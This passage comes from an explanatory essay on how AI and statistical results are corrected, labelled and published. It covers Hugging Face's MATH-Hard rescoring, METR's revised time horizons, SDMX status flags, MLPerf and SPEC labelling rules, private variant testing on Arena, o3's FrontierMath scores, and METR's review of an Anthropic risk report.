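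This time the revision attracted "little fanfare", according to American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare*. It was less than a tenth the size of the previous one, so the calm may not mean people have become more used to revisions. On 4 December BLS reported a loss of 6,000 jobs in November and revised earlier months down by 78,000. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, called this "soft but not terrible" and advised readers not to overreact to a single report.

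### Rescoring a mathematics benchmark

AI benchmark maintainers may have to correct an answer key, repair faulty tasks, replace scoring code or retire a test. Fixing a wrong answer or a broken grader is a correction in ONS's sense. Replacing a test that has become too easy is closer to a major revision, which maintainers can plan and announce.

A well-documented correction took place in February 2025 on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One of the leaderboard's tests, MATH-Hard, has 1,324 difficult school and university problems. The prompt gave each model five worked examples showing that it should end with a set phrase containing its final answer. The scoring code extracted the answer, converted it to a standard mathematical form and compared it with the correct one.

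Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes errors at every step:

| Step | What the model wrote | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the answer | A correct answer in a box, without the set phrase | The code found no answer |
| Convert it | An interval, a matrix or "100%" | The code could not read it |
| Compare it | 0.333333 where the correct answer was 1/3 | The code treated them as different |

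Hugging Face replaced the scoring code with a new program, Math-Verify, and re-evaluated all 3,751 models that developers had submitted. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, which raised their scores by 4.66 percentage points. Algebra scores rose the most, by 8.27 points, because algebra answers are often sets or matrices. In extreme cases, a model gained nearly 90 points on one of the algebra sections.

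The error was very uneven, so adding 4.66 points to every old score would not have fixed the ranking. Scores for Alibaba's Qwen models more than doubled. Scores for DeepSeek's models almost tripled, because these models usually put their answers in boxes. Nvidia's AceMath models moved to the top of the MATH-Hard ranking. On the overall leaderboard, which combined several tests, the first four places stayed the same, but some models rose by 200 places or more.

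The old scores measured a mixture of mathematical ability and how well models followed a required format, and a company whose software needs answers in a fixed format might care about both. But anyone who took the test's name literally and read the scores as a measure of mathematics alone would have badly underrated some models.

Users had reported problems, and Hugging Face staff noticed that Qwen's scores were far below those its developers had published. A large gap between two sources' scores for the same model is often the first sign of a scoring fault.

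Hugging Face handled the correction well in most respects. It explained the cause with examples, re-evaluated every model, and published the old and new top 20 side by side. *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings* argues from this case that every score should also stay linked to the version of the scoring code that produced it. Otherwise, someone who finds two MATH-Hard scores for one model can't tell whether the model or the scoring changed.

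### When old and new scores can be compared

Two scores are comparable if they come from the same tasks, scoring code and test settings. If the maintainers have changed any of these, the scores may still be comparable, depending on how much they changed and what they kept.

When a correction affects only a few questions, the most it can change a score is easy to calculate. If the maintainers correct the answers to 10 of 500 questions, the correction can't move any model's score by more than 2 percentage points. Suppose one model scored 70% before the correction and another scored 75% after it. The first would score at most 72% under the new answer key, so the second would still be at least 3 points ahead, leaving aside chance variation between runs.

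When a larger share of the tasks has changed, readers need results for the unchanged ones. Suppose maintainers repair 10 of 100 tasks. An older model scored 70 before the repair, and a newer one scores 76 after it. If the older model passed 68 of the 90 unchanged tasks and the newer one passed 67, the newer model's whole lead comes from the repaired tasks. Maintainers can publish this comparison only if they have kept the results for each task.

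When METR released version 1.1 of its time-horizon tasks, it changed too much for either approach to work well. Only 102 of the 228 tasks in the new set carried over unchanged from the old one. Switching task sets made the ratio of GPT-5's horizon to that of one version of GPT-4 about 3.6 times as large, so no single factor could convert the old horizons to the new ones.

If the evaluator has saved the models' answers, it can apply new scoring code to them without running the models again. But if repairing a task changes the wording of a question, the evaluator has to run each model on that task again, because the saved answers were to a different question.

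### Why re-running only some models breaks a series

Running every model again costs money, so maintainers may be tempted to update only the newest or most popular ones. In this invented example, new scoring code accepts correct answers that the old code rejected:

| Model released in | Old scoring | New scoring | New scoring for the last two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 40 | 46 | 40 |
| April | 44 | 49 | 44 |
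| July | 47 | 55 | 55 |
| October | 50 | 56 | 56 |

Both complete columns show an improvement of 10 points over the year. The mixed column shows 16, including an 11-point jump between April and July that looks like a breakthrough. The improvement between the April and July models was 3 points under one scoring method and 6 under the other. The mistake is hard to spot on a chart because every number in the mixed column is a genuine result.

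Correcting only some models' scores can also distort the ranking. Qwen models' low scores first alerted Hugging Face to the scoring errors. If it had rescored only those models, they would have overtaken DeepSeek's partly because someone had noticed their errors first. The models whose developers complain most don't necessarily have the largest errors.

If a company has withdrawn an old model and nobody saved its answers, an evaluator can't recalculate its score. The evaluator should then leave the old score out of the new series and mark a break between the old series and the new one. It can also publish results for several models under both the old and new versions of the evaluation, so that readers can see how much the change matters. Statistical agencies face the same choice after a major revision. The IMF wants them to recalculate the series as far back as they can, provide at least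 five years of consistent figures, and tell users where the new series begins.

### Retiring a benchmark

The Open LLM Leaderboard had already replaced its tests once before the MATH-Hard correction. *Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that Hugging Face switched to harder tests at a time when test questions were increasingly leaking into models' training data. A model might score 80% on an old test and 45% on a new one, and someone who saw only the two scores could think it had got worse. Even a full re-run, which gives every model a score on the new test, can't make old and new scores comparable, because the new test measures something different.

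Retired scores also remain in circulation. About two million people had visited the Open LLM Leaderboard in the year before that change, and any scores they had copied into reports or slides would have stayed there. A maintainer who retires a test should therefore keep the old results available, with the closing date and the reason beside them. A reader who saw "closed in June because models had seen the questions" would know to distrust the last scores, but one who saw "closed in June because the best models scored 98%" could still use the earlier ones. The leaderboard is no longer active, according to a comment under Hugging Face's announcement of the MATH-Hard correction.

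## How can a warning be attached to the number itself?

A warning has to stay with the number when people copy it, because a closing notice on a retired leaderboard doesn't help someone who sees an old score in a slide. Publishers can store a warning code beside the number in the data, set rules for anyone who repeats the number, or word the figure so that it is hard to quote without the warning.

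### Status flags in official data

A status flag is a code that an agency stores with a single number, for instance to mark it as provisional. Statistical agencies exchange data in a standard format called SDMX, which comes with a shared list of these codes. SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025) includes the following:

| Code | Name | When an agency uses it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Normal value | It has enough confidence in the figure, or doesn't expect a dramatic revision |
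| P | Provisional value | It used its standard method but almost certainly expects to revise the figure |
| E | Estimated value | It calculated the figure from limited data, for example before all the data had arrived |
| G | Experimental value | Its definitions or collection methods are still under development |
| U | Low reliability | The figure exists, but its quality is low |
| V | Unvalidated value | It is passing on a figure without having checked its quality |
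| B | Time series break | The content or method differs from the previous period's |

The word "preliminary" can cover several of these codes. Results from half the runs of a well-tested benchmark would need a P, while results from a new grader that is still being tried out would need a G. But the codes overlap, because SDMX also allows E for experimental data and for low-quality data, so two agencies can flag the same problem differently. SDMX acknowledges that the list mixes different concepts for practical and historical reasons.

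In a data file, the flag has its own column. These figures are invented:

| Month | Unemployment rate (%) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 5.6 | A |
| September 2026 | 4.9 | B |
| October 2026 | 4.7 | P |

A chart made from the first two columns shows a fall of 0.9 points in two months. The third column, status, shows that 0.7 points of the fall came in the month when the agency changed its method, and that the agency expects to revise the October figure. Because the chart can be drawn without the status column, people can leave it out without deciding to, and readers can't tell from the chart that anything is missing.

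A lost flag can mislead users instead of just leaving them unsure of a figure's status. In databases where the status is optional, SDMX lets users assume that a value with no code is normal. This saves work, since most values are normal, but users may then take a provisional October figure that has lost its P as settled. In November 2025 SDMX added a code for "unknown", which prevents the mistake if whoever handles the data remembers to use it.

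Readers also need to know what the codes mean. Eurostat uses lower-case letters in its database, such as "p" for provisional and "b" for a break, but tells its authors to replace the "b" with a vertical bar in publications. Statistics Portugal marks provisional values with "&" and preliminary ones with "//". An editor who doesn't know the system could easily mistake an ampersand after a number for a typing error and delete it.

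Flags become harder to manage when an agency combines figures, as Eurostat does to produce EU totals. In *Aggregating flags*, Mészáros describes a method in which agencies rank the flags in advance and give the total the highest-ranked flag among its parts. Suppose the order is B, D (definition differs), F (forecast), E, P, U, and six countries' figures have the flags P, BP, U, PE, D and U. The total gets a B because of one country, and nothing shows that three of the six figures are provisional and two are unreliable. Mészáros calls the method easy to implement but points out that one flag can override the majority. An AI index that averages a dozen benchmarks would need a similar rule, preferably one that accounts for how much each benchmark contributes.

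Flags help keep a warning with its number when data move between databases, so users don't have to find a separate methods note. But people can still copy the number without the flag, and apparently nobody has measured how often they do.

### "Unverified" on MLPerf results

MLCommons, an industry consortium, owns MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. It reviews the results that its members and partners submit, and as part of the review it has competing companies inspect each other's code. Other companies can also run the tests, and members can run them without submitting the results, but MLCommons has not checked those scores.

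MLCommons' *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* require anyone who publishes a result that MLCommons hasn't verified to put the word "unverified" next to each score and to add the sentence "Result not verified by MLCommons Association." The text, table or figure must also name the company, the benchmark and its version, and the system it ran on. Anyone who compares an unverified result with a verified one must add a footnote saying that the unverified one may not have followed the MLPerf method. Companies that didn't submit their results must also wait two weeks after the official publication date before publishing them, so the reviewed results come out first.

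Anyone can report a breach. Once MLCommons has confirmed it and notified the company, the company has three business days to take the material down. MLCommons lists further penalties that it can apply:

- It can ask for corrections to blog posts, papers and other published material.
- If the breach happened at a public event, it can direct the company to issue a public correction.
- It can issue its own public statement about the breach.
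- It can ban the company from submitting results.
- If the company keeps breaking the rules, it can permanently mark the results as non-compliant in its database.

These sanctions are strong by the standards of AI evaluation, and MLCommons can impose them because it owns the MLPerf trademark. The trademark gives it power over companies that advertise their scores, but much less over journalists who report what a company announced. The rules can still help journalists by ensuring that the announcement includes the word. In the trial with UK press offices, a caveat almost never reached the news unless the press release contained it.

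News reports do sometimes keep the word "unverified". In April 2025 AIwire (2025) reported that an Nvidia system had processed nearly 900,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second "in an unverified submission". But under MLCommons' rules an unverified result is one that the company has not submitted for review, so a reader might wrongly think that MLCommons had received the result and not yet reviewed it.

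The required footnote is less likely to stay with the number. MLCommons' sample footnote surrounds the one useful sentence with notices about trademarks and unauthorised use. When a picture appears with text, MLCommons wants the footnote in the text rather than in the picture. This makes the footnote easier to read on the original page, but anyone who shares only the picture will lose it. If the picture shows the score, the word "unverified" should at least appear beside the score.

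### A preview result that expires

MLPerf has a separate "preview" mark for results from systems that customers can't yet buy or rent. Under the 2024 rules, MLCommons required a company that submitted a preview result to resubmit the system as an available product, either in the next round or in the first round after 140 days, whichever came later. If the company didn't, or if the finished product was slower than the preview by more than chance variation could explain, MLCommons marked the preview result as invalid.

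For example, a company that submitted a preview on 1 February would reach day 140 on 21 June. If the next rounds were in May and August, it would have until August.

MLPerf's preview mark has a deadline and a penalty that applies if the company does nothing. Most labels for unfinished work have neither, and UK statistics producers can extend the timetable for an "in development" label. An AI leaderboard could copy the MLPerf rule for models that a laboratory tests before release, so that a score would lapse unless the released model matched it by a set date.

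But the penalty arrives months later, when newer results have replaced the preview and many buyers have already decided. It also doesn't change existing copies of the result. MLCommons' *MLPerf Inference* page links to a log of results that it has changed or invalidated since publication, but a buyer with an old brochure would have to know that the log exists.

### "Est." inside the graph

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) runs benchmarks for computer hardware and software. Its rules, updated in May 2026, focus more on what happens when people take a result out of context.

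SPEC calls a number an estimate if it didn't come from a test that followed all the rules. Some of its benchmarks allow companies to publish estimates if they mark each one. In SPEC's example, a company writes a score as "198(est)" because it tested hardware that was not yet in production. Companies must plainly show the word "estimated" or "est." within a graph, for instance in the title, in the legend or next to the number. SPEC recommends that researchers who can't meet the rules, perhaps because they simulated a chip that doesn't exist, add "(nc)", for non-compliant, after each mention of the metric. Their diagrams, tables and abstracts must each contain enough context to avoid misleading readers, who often see them separately.

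A screenshot of a SPEC graph should still show that a number is an estimate, which addresses the weakness in MLCommons' rule about pictures. If someone copies "198(est)" into an email, the mark is copied too. If they paste it into a spreadsheet, the program treats it as text, and they have to delete the mark before they can calculate with the number. A status flag in its own column stays in place during calculations but is easily left behind when someone copies the value. A publisher could use both, with the mark in charts and prose and the flag in the data file.

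Even if "est." stays attached to a number, it may not change what readers think. When van der Bles and colleagues put "estimated" in front of a figure, people found it no less certain than the bare number. The abbreviation also covers very different cases. SPEC applies it to any number that didn't come from a compliant test, whether the source was a "whiteboard or dartboard" or a careful test that missed a single requirement. SPEC encourages but doesn't require companies to explain how they made an estimate.

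In some cases SPEC bans estimates altogether. For its CPU 2026 benchmark, SPEC accepts marked estimates of speed but none of energy use.

SPEC's rules describe a process for deciding on breaches and penalties without listing the penalties, but it has marked down results after publishing them. According to Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*, SPEC found that an Intel compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions for a processor, contained an optimisation aimed at two of SPEC's own tests. The higher scores were a poor guide to how fast the processors would run anything else. SPEC added a note to each affected result, and ServeTheHome, a technology site, found more than 2,000 results with the note.

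Anyone who opens one of those results can now read what went wrong, which is more than METR's dated log offered readers of its corrected time horizons. But SPEC put the explanation under the heading "Compiler Notes", where a buyer comparing two servers might not look, and scores people had already copied did not change. Neither SPEC's rules nor MLCommons' cite any test of whether readers notice or understand the required marks.

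### Leaderboards and shared data formats for AI

Arena, a site that ranks AI models by asking people to vote between pairs of answers, marks some of its scores as "preliminary". Visitors to the site can see the mark, but it may be missing from exported data. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) notes that Chatbot Arena (Arena's former name) and other public leaderboards export only limited structured information with their scores. If the mark isn't in the export, anyone who works from that data sees an ordinary score.

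The *Leaderboard Submission Policy* of LRDBench, a small project that benchmarks statistical estimators, requires that warnings, missing uncertainty figures and invalid estimates stay visible in exported outputs. The rule takes little effort to follow, and larger leaderboards could adopt it.

Every Eval Ever is itself an attempt to keep AI results together with their context. It is a shared format and a public database, and by May 2026 it held more than 200,000 results, covering 22,235 models. A record includes:

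- who ran the test, and whether that was the model's developer or an independent party
- whether the score came from a paper or leaderboard or directly from a run
- which model the evaluator tested, and through which provider or software
- settings such as the model's randomness
- whether a higher score is better, and the range of possible scores
- any standard error or confidence interval

The database can also keep conflicting results. One early model, LLaMA 65B, has scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the knowledge test MMLU, because evaluators ran the test with different software. The maintainers store both scores, with the difference visible in the records. They don't alter a record after accepting it, and they handle errors through explicit corrections and retractions. As with the vintages that Eurostat keeps, readers can still find the original record after a correction.

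Batzner and colleagues' account of the format doesn't mention a field for maturity. Someone submitting a result could write "preliminary" in the section for additional details, but a program that draws charts from the data wouldn't be set up to check for it there. The gap may be due to how the format's contributors chose its fields. They included a field only if at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most of them considered it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected that others could supply it. Arena's mark seems to meet the first condition, but the other two are harder to meet while so few evaluators say whether their scores are final.

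The Evaluation Cards of Reuel and colleagues come closer with an optional status field, but the field describes a model or a benchmark, not a single score. A score on a well-maintained benchmark can still come from half-finished runs, and the field has no value to indicate this. If nobody fills in the field, the site omits it, so readers aren't reminded that the status is unknown.

Adding a field would not be enough, because evaluators often leave fields empty. On average, each of the 31 kinds of source in Batzner and colleagues' database gave the randomness setting for 23% of its results and the number of samples behind the uncertainty estimate for 30%. A new maturity field would probably be filled in no more often at first, so it would matter a great deal how software treated the blanks. Every Eval Ever explicitly records unknown settings as missing, and a maturity field should work in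 the same way. If blanks counted as "normal", as SDMX allows, nearly every AI score would appear to be final.

### A version in the name

People who drop every other detail usually keep the name of the measure, since the number means nothing without it. Putting the version in the name is therefore an easy way to keep the version attached to the number. SPEC puts a year in the names of its benchmarks, such as SPECjvm 98 and SPECjvm 2008, and forbids direct comparisons between results from benchmarks with different years in their names. It makes an exception for historical trends, where a company can link the two scales by testing the same systems on both, as long as it makes clear that the comparison is approximate.

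A vague name can make two correct numbers look like a contradiction. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text, and lower is better. To calculate it, an evaluator adds up the model's prediction errors over the whole text (L), divides by the number of units in the text (N), and takes the exponential:

perplexity = e^(L / N)

Some programs calculate perplexity per token and others per word. A text has fewer words than tokens, so the per-word figure is higher. Batzner and colleagues calculated both from the same Llama-2-7B predictions and got 5.47 per token and 8.79 per word. A reader who saw both figures labelled "perplexity" might think that one version of the model was much worse. Labelling them "token perplexity" and "word perplexity" would prevent that.

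The name of an AI benchmark often doesn't specify exactly what a score measures. Reuel and colleagues trace the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on "MATH" through five levels, from a family of benchmarks down to a particular way of scoring. The figure is GPT-5's accuracy on the advanced section of a test called MATH-500, as published by the company Artificial Analysis. The researchers' software attaches warnings to that full path rather than to the name "MATH", so a problem with one section doesn't cast doubt on the others.

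Nobody will put all five levels in a headline, but a version number is short enough to fit. Writers can still cut it, and only people who know that versions differ will recognize it as a warning. If METR had published "TH1 138 minutes" and "TH1.1 214 minutes" for GPT-5, a careful reader would have seen that the two figures came from different sets of tasks, though a hurried reader might have concluded that the model had improved.

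### Bounds, ranges and fewer digits

The publisher can also change how the number itself looks. Suppose a model passes 153 of 200 tasks. The score is 76.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 71% to 82%. The publisher could report it in several ways:

| Form | What the publisher writes | What might be left after careless copying |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 76.5% (95% interval 71–82%) | 76.5% |
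| Fewer digits | About three-quarters | Three-quarters |
| Range without a midpoint | Between 71% and 82% | Up to 82% |
| Lower bound | At least 71% | 71% |

Rounding is the only one of these that a later writer can't undo, because nobody can recover the exact figure from "three-quarters". A rounded figure is also more likely to still hold after a small correction. If METR had described the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as "more than ten hours", the wording would have fitted both the original estimate of 14.5 hours and the corrected one of 12. However, researchers need exact figures to check or combine results. The publisher can put those in the data file, but a journalist may find them there and print 76.5% anyway.

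A rounded figure looks imprecise, but readers can't tell whether the cause is a small sample or a faulty grader.

Publishing a range with no midpoint makes it harder to quote a single number, which is what nearly everyone repeated from METR's results. Writers can still quote the more exciting end or calculate the midpoint. This format is better studied than the other methods here. Van der Bles and colleagues found that it lowers trust, but they didn't test whether people repeated the range correctly.

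When choosing which bound to report, a publisher should consider what readers will believe if the words in front of the number are dropped, as happened when someone repeated METR's "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview as 16 hours. If "at least 71%" describes how often a medical assistant gives correct advice, a reader who sees only 71% will trust the assistant slightly too little, which is fairly safe. If it describes how often a model succeeds at hacking into servers, the same reader will underestimate the danger. "Up to 82%" would be safer there, because the figure is still at the high end without "up to". Choosing the bound this way helps only if the interval covers the main sources of error, which it doesn't when the test's grader is faulty.

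In the press-office trial, cautious wording in the main claim survived more often than a separate caveat did. This is a reason to expect bounds and rounded figures to last longer than a footnote, but the trial tested words such as "may" in health news and did not test either of these forms.

### Groups instead of ranks

A ranking turns small differences into an order. If four models score 71, 70, 69 and 58, each with a margin of 3 points, numbering them from one to four suggests that the first beat the second. Putting the first three in a top group, with the fourth below, avoids suggesting this. The company with the highest score can still truthfully announce that it is "in the top group", but it can't copy "number one" from the table.

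Groups create a new problem at their edges. If the top group begins at 70%, models with 70.1% and 69.9% end up in different groups although nobody could tell them apart. A half-point correction can then move a model up or down a group, making the change look much more important than it is. Publishers can reduce this problem by drawing the lines at natural gaps between scores, but new models will soon fill those gaps.

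Grades can also become separated from their names in a database. Every Eval Ever stores levels such as low, medium and high as whole numbers, with the names in a separate field. Someone who copied only the numbers could easily average a 1 and a 3 and report a 2, as if the distance between the levels had been measured.

### Saying what a score must not be used for

A publisher can tell readers directly what they shouldn't do with a result, whereas a warning such as "preliminary" leaves them to work it out. When MLCommons released version 0.5 of its AI Safety benchmark in 2024, it said that the benchmark should not be used to assess the safety of AI systems. This warning was unusually clear and would have been difficult to reword as anything milder. Anyone who read it while hoping to use the benchmark to choose a safe model would have known that it applied to them.

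The benchmark's name undermined the warning. "AI Safety" described the purpose that MLCommons had ruled out, and more people see a benchmark's name than read the restrictions on its use. The "0.5" suggested to software developers that the product was unfinished, but many other people would have taken it for an ordinary version number. A name such as "AI Safety trial questions" would have conveyed some of the warning. There doesn't seem to be any study of how often people who cited the benchmark repeated the restriction or followed it.

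Later that year MLCommons replaced it with AILuminate, which is meant for assessing safety and gives each system a grade, such as "Very Good". MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* are much stricter than the MLPerf rules. Anyone who states an official grade must include the system, the benchmark's full name, version and language, and the date they looked up the result. MLCommons bans publishing any unofficial results, including those from the practice tests it offers developers.

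A developer may discuss practice results internally, as long as it makes clear that they are unofficial and says which test produced them. Even MLCommons's example of an internal message leaves out the word "unofficial", though it names the practice test.

If everyone complied, a ban would work better than any label, because no one would see a number without its warning. But a ban also stops people from publishing bad news. If a university team ran the practice test on a popular chatbot and got worrying answers, it could not report them under these rules, however carefully it labelled them. The MLPerf rules would have let the team publish an equivalent result with the word "unverified" beside it.

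## Who decides that a result is ready, and when does "preliminary" become an excuse?

The organisation that runs an AI evaluation usually also decides whether the result is ready to publish and whether to call it preliminary. A laboratory testing its own model therefore decides whether its own evidence is good enough, often just before it starts selling the model. MLCommons can discipline companies that misuse its trademark, but this power covers only its own benchmarks.

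### Publishing early or waiting

An early result is most useful when people have to act before the final one arrives. A hospital choosing a model this month can't use a better measurement that appears in the spring. Delay also matters when a company is already using a model internally. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that a model can be helping to build its successor while the public record still ends with the previous generation.

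Releasing results early, rather than waiting until there is nothing left to fix, also lets outsiders help find mistakes. Hugging Face's users reported problems with its mathematics scores, and other researchers could reanalyse METR's time horizons because METR had published its data.

An early result can cause a false alarm or, more dangerously, false reassurance. People may also keep citing a first figure after it has been corrected. A few pages still give 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, although most later reports used the corrected figure.

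How sure an evaluator should be before publishing depends on how much harm would come from publishing a false finding or delaying a true one. Suppose an early test suggests that a model can help people break into power stations, and the evaluator thinks the finding has a 30% chance of holding up. Another month of testing would settle it. If the finding is right, a warning now would prevent £10 million of damage during that month. If it is wrong, the false alarm would waste £2 million. On average, a warning now would prevent £3 million of damage (30% of £10 million) and waste £1.4 million (70% of £2 million), so the evaluator should publish now and say that the finding is probably wrong.

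If the evaluator instead announced that the model was safe, there would still be a 30% chance that it was dangerous, and people who relaxed their defences would risk the larger loss. So it is reasonable to require stronger evidence before publishing reassurance than before publishing a warning. But the "preliminary" label should depend only on the evidence, and both announcements should carry it because they would rest on the same unfinished tests.

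A statistical agency usually suffers more for a wrong figure than for a late one, so it may wait too long. A laboratory's incentives mostly run the other way, since a good score helps sell a model and a worrying one might delay its release. Time pressure makes this worse. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers write model reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and their reporting standard includes questions about how long a developer allowed for interpreting the results before release and whether anyone notably disagreed. Independent evaluators are tempted instead by the attention that a record result brings.

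### METR's threshold and the ONS's

METR publishes a time horizon once the model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind". Producing that estimate typically takes at least one to two weeks. Staff try the model on a small set of development tasks and choose a scaffold, then launch about 1,000 runs on a separate set of tasks. They often have to restart runs because the software breaks or a task needs fixing.

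METR doesn't say how precise an estimate has to be. The first figure for Opus 4.6 met the standard even though its interval ran from 6 to 98 hours. Publishing only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview was a sensible use of the rule, because an evaluator who lacks an exact number can usually still publish something.

A missing result is harder to interpret. METR's page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without a time horizon. METR explains that it has limited capacity and that its chart isn't a complete record of the most capable models. But a reader still can't tell whether METR never tested a particular model or tested it and distrusted the result.

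In August 2026, ONS, the UK's statistics office, decided that it was too early to publish even "research outputs" from the Transformed Labour Force Survey, the planned replacement for its employment survey, Allwork.Space reported. In the UK system, research comes before the "in development" label, so ONS was declining to publish the figures in their most tentative form. It had once given November 2026 as the earliest date for switching to the new survey. It now plans to publish a detailed transition plan in early 2027 and to decide in July 2027 whether it and its users are ready to switch that November.

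While it waits, ONS has to keep paying for two surveys, which it says also affects their quality, and users have to rely on the old one. But the old survey still gives them a figure, and the new one should run for many years. An AI evaluator that waited 15 months, however, might publish its result after most people had stopped using the model.

ONS and METR both rely on their own judgement of what is good enough. The ONS approach has the clear advantage that users know when the next decision is due. METR could offer something similar by listing each model it has tested but not yet reported on, with the reason and an expected date. ONS was still willing to publish some rough work, and seven weeks later it released its experimental reweighting of the old survey, clearly marked as unofficial.

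### Testing many versions and publishing the best

A published score can mislead even if the test was sound, because the publisher may have run the test many times and shown only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of Arena, the voting site then called Chatbot Arena. They used data on about two million contests between pairs of models, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

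Singh and colleagues found that a few large companies had privately tested many variants of a model on Arena and published only some of the results. Meta tested 27 variants in a single month before releasing Llama 4. Arena did not require companies to publish every variant's score, and the researchers add that nothing guaranteed that customers could use the version on the leaderboard.

Choosing the best score inflates it because every score contains some luck. Arena fits a statistical model to the votes, known as the Bradley-Terry model, which takes account of how strong each opponent was. On the resulting scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes. After 3,000 votes against similar opponents, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points. If a company tests N identical variants and publishes the highest score, the expected result is:

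published score = true score + c × standard error

Here c is the average distance above the mean, in standard deviations, of the largest of N random draws from a bell curve. It grows with N, but more and more slowly.

| Identical variants tested | c | Expected inflation after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.0 | 13 points |
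| 50 | 2.25 | 14 points |

Arena disputed the size of the effect. It put the inflation at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the rough figure in the table, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. It objected to a simulation by Singh and colleagues in which private testing raised scores by more than 100 points. The simulation drew scores from a bell curve centred on 1,200, and Arena argued that the researchers had chosen the curve's width arbitrarily.

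The two figures seem to describe different things. For the best of 27 variants to score 100 points above the average, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of about 50 points. Chance in the voting is far too small to produce that spread, so most of it would have to come from real differences between the variants. Arena thinks that helping companies find their best model is a good use of a benchmark. That is fair if the company releases the variant it picked, but if it releases a different one, the whole advantage is misleading. The high Arena score that Meta advertised for Llama 4 came from an experimental version tuned for conversation, not the model people could download.

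Singh and colleagues also entered the same model twice, and it scored 1,069 and 1,054. Arena replied that the gap was ordinary noise, because the confidence intervals of roughly 20 to 27 points either side overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, since a company that can withdraw scores can exploit the noise by entering a model twice and keeping only the 1,069.

Some other disagreements concern fairness between companies. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from Arena's contests, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received less than a third. In an experiment, training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain might not carry over to human voters.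 It also said that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider.

Neither side was neutral. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which enters its own models on Arena. Arena noted that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, more than it had tested for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say Cohere launched its private variants to measure the effect of private testing.

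"The Leaderboard Illusion" recommended that Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit how many private variants each company could test at once, to three for example. Arena made a weaker promise, which was to mark a score "provisional" if the company had tested more than 10 models in parallel and remove the mark once the released model had received another 2,000 votes.

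That promise solves much of the problem, but not all of it. A company that tests exactly 10 variants avoids the mark, although its expected inflation is about two-thirds of what it would be with 50. And if Arena combines 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, half of the original inflation from luck is still in the score when the mark disappears. For the best of 27 identical variants, that would be about 8 points, which is too little to matter to most users but enough to change the order of closely matched models. Printing "best of 27 variants" next to the score would be more informative than "provisional", because readers could then judge how much luck to expect.

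### OpenAI's o3 and FrontierMath

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3, a model it had not yet released, had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems. No earlier model had passed 2%. The research group Epoch AI had created the benchmark with funding from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Epoch AI disclosed this only when OpenAI announced o3. In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3, which scored about 10%.

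| | OpenAI, December 2024 | Epoch AI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Version of o3 | Before release | As released |
| Computing effort | Very high | Probably lower |
| Problems | Probably 180 | 290 |
| Score | About 25% | About 10% |

Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or an easier selection of problems. The selection probably doesn't explain the whole difference. A score of 25% on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the added problems would still have scored 15.5%.

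OpenAI's figure wasn't necessarily false, since a version of o3 could apparently solve a quarter of the problems with enough computing power. OpenAI's December chart also showed a lower score, close to Epoch AI's, for a setting that used less. But people remembered 25% as the score of "o3", and then OpenAI released a different version under that name. MLPerf's rule for previews was designed for this kind of case. It makes a company test the finished product or lose the result.

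Neither of o3's scores would help anyone choose a model today, because the best models had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to Benjamin Todd's October review of AI forecasts.

### When the label depends on the news

A laboratory that publishes every result can still mislead people by calling the alarming ones preliminary and the reassuring ones conclusive. Suppose it runs two tests of equal size and quality. One indicates that the model can't help with weapons, and the laboratory writes that its tests "confirm" this. The other indicates that the model can help with hacking, and the laboratory writes of "early signs that need further study". Each sentence might be defensible alone, so the bias shows only when someone compares them and asks whether the laboratory would have used the same words if the results had been reversed.

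There doesn't seem to be any systematic study of how often this happens. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic, because the company let METR compare its public risk reports with private material. Other laboratories may label their results better or worse, but outsiders have less evidence about them.

Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 risk report that Opus 4.6, and any less capable Anthropic model, posed a very low risk of causing catastrophe by automating research and development. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), most of the tests of autonomous work had become too easy for the model, so the conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. In its original review, METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

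METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after Anthropic's report, including METR's own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic reached what METR thought was the right conclusion, but stated it more firmly than its evidence allowed.

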